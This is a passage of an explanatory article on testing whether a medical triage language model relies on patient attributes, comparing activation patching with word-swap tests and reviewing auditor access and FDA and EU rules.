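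The cases should include unclear ones as well as textbook ones. McKinney and colleagues suggest taking consecutive patients, which stops a researcher from selecting the clear descriptions on which patching works best. They also recommend testing at hospitals other than the one where the developer built the system. Another hospital may have different patients, templates and abbreviations, and any of these could change which components carry information about the complaint.

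Results for subgroups need larger samples than people may expect. McKinney and colleagues recommend planning separate analyses by age group, sex, race and ethnicity. Suppose the developer tests 500 pairs, of which 40 concern patients over 80, and none of those 40 pairs shows a label flip. The 95% interval for the flip rate in that group reaches about 9%, so she can't claim that fewer than 5% of labels flip. To make that claim for every subgroup she wants to cover, she would need at least 72 pairs in each, with no flips.

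She should set her limits before seeing any results, and clinicians should help choose them. A flip that sends a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room is much worse than one that sends a patient with indigestion to the emergency room, so a single limit of 5% for both is hard to defend. The hospital might accept 5% for flips towards "urgent" and 1% for flips away from it.

All of this evidence applies to one version of the model. McKinney and colleagues advise testing a locked version, because models can change when developers update them. After an update, the researcher should search for the relevant components again and then repeat the test on new cases, rather than only remeasuring the old components. Instruction tuning moved the peak for fact recall in Qwen3 by six layers, and after a similar shift in the triage model, she would be patching a place that no longer matters.

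### Do internal tests add anything to testing behaviour?

Most of these precautions would also apply to a hospital that only swapped words in the input and counted the model's labels. Two recent studies report rather discouraging results on whether looking inside the model adds anything.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to predict a model's behaviour. They first collected odd behaviours from real conversations and looked for the cause of each by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30.

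A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15. In some conditions Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target model's activations. The tools were sparse autoencoders and two kinds of trained models that describe activations in words.

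None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it. The tools' descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

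Karvonen and colleagues deliberately excluded activation patching, so this result is not evidence against it. They let the tools read activations but not change them, because a predictor that could patch would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it was supposed to predict. If anything, the result supports intervening, since it shows again that being able to decode information from a model's activations says little about whether the model uses it. In a companion post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, they advise treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive and, ideally, checking them by changing the prompt or the activations.

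In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor needs a model's weights. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed 6. The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations using either a network's weights or only its predictions. It recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. Its results with the weights were not measurably different from its results with only the predictions.

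Another network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. Liu and Yang asked the auditor to find the affected group, and gave it an unbiased network as a control:

| Auditor | Found the group | False alarms on the unbiased network |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, weights but no calculations | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, calculations with weights | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
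| GPT-6 Astra, calculations with predictions only | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Exhaustive search by a script, predictions only | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The script took less than a second, but it put the age boundary at 70, and Liu and Yang had designed its search knowing what form the bias took. Repairing the network was the only step that required the weights, and a script did slightly better than the language model at that too.

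With three runs per condition, these results can't rule out a modest advantage from the weights. The setting also made behaviour easy to test. The networks had at most 20 inputs, each a separate number, so an auditor could change a patient's sex and nothing else, which nobody can do reliably with a hospital note. Liu and Yang's questions were also about how predictions depend on inputs. An auditor can in principle answer such questions completely from the predictions, so access to the weights had little to add.

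Word swaps should be the first test of the triage model. If changing "man" to "woman" flips 12% of labels in pairs that clinicians said should match, the claim that the model ignores sex is false, whatever patching shows. Patching becomes useful when the claim is about how the model reaches its answer, such as whether sex affects urgency only through the diagnosis. It may also help when the input has no suitable words to swap. For example, a loan application may never state the applicant's sex, but a researcher could try to find the model's internal estimate of it, replace that estimate, and see whether the decision changes. Such a result would need more checking than a word swap because it would have all the problems of testing a learned direction.

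### What access does an outside checker need?

The access that a checker needs depends on the claim:

| Task | Access to the model |
|---|---|
| Count changed labels | Submit descriptions to a fixed version and read the answers |
| Measure the logit difference | Also see the scores or log-probabilities of both labels |
| Patch activations | Read and overwrite internal activations |
| Use attribution patching | Also compute gradients |
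| Repair the model | Change the weights |

Log-probabilities are enough for the second task because the difference between the two labels' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A hospital that reaches the model through a service that returns only text can't measure even this difference, and has to count labels over many cases instead.

Patching usually requires a copy of the weights, but a developer who wants to keep them secret could run the checker's patches on her own servers. The checker would then have to trust that the model on those servers is the one the hospital uses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists both third-party access to models and the verification of their properties as unsolved problems. Even with the weights, the checker can't repeat the developer's analysis without her code, prompts, random seeds and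 the list of components she chose before the final test.

### What do reviewers and regulators ask for?

Clinical researchers don't yet treat activation patching as a standard test. In the October 2026 revision of their primer, McKinney and colleagues mention patching once, in a passage on assessing how models reason. They note that a model's written reasoning can differ from the process behind its answer, and list patching and probes as part of a "future, though still experimental, direction". The methods they cover in detail are benchmarks, expert review of outputs and clinical trials. Describing patching as experimental seems right, because few medical patching studies exist and their results often changed on new data.

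The main US document on evidence for medical AI is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is still a non-binding draft. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the evidence named in the draft includes sensitivity, specificity, AUROC, repeatability studies and subgroup analyses. FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025) adds that the agency wants validation data from sites that did not supply the training data, a statistical analysis plan written beforehand, and evidence that users can understand the device. The triage developer should do much of this anyway, but these requests concern the device's performance and its users, not its internal states. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports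 that finishing this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

A triage tool built on a language model would probably come closest to the generative category. The FDA published a discussion paper on such devices in August 2026. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for comment. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes the proposed evaluation before sale as an assessment of competency, which combines benchmarks with confirmation in clinical use and so again tests what the device does.

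The rules for updates are more developed. In August 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that an approved plan lets the manufacturer make the changes it covers without a new application for each, though some modifications still require one. The triage developer could use such a plan to commit to repeating her reliance tests after every update.

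In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Lan and colleagues report that, according to accompanying guidance, the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency this requires. They describe both the European and American rules as setting requirements for outcomes but leaving the method open. On that reading, neither the FDA's draft nor the AI Act requires interventions on a model's internals. A developer could offer either a patching result or an attention heatmap to help users interpret the output, and the hospital would have to judge its value.

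Lending rules come closest to requiring a test of reliance. In 2023, according to Lan and colleagues, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic explanations for refusing credit. A lender that refused someone because of spending data had to identify the specific behaviours that triggered the decision. Such an explanation is a causal claim about one applicant, who could be misled if it is wrong. The lender can test it without examining the model's internals, by changing the spending data in question and running the application again.
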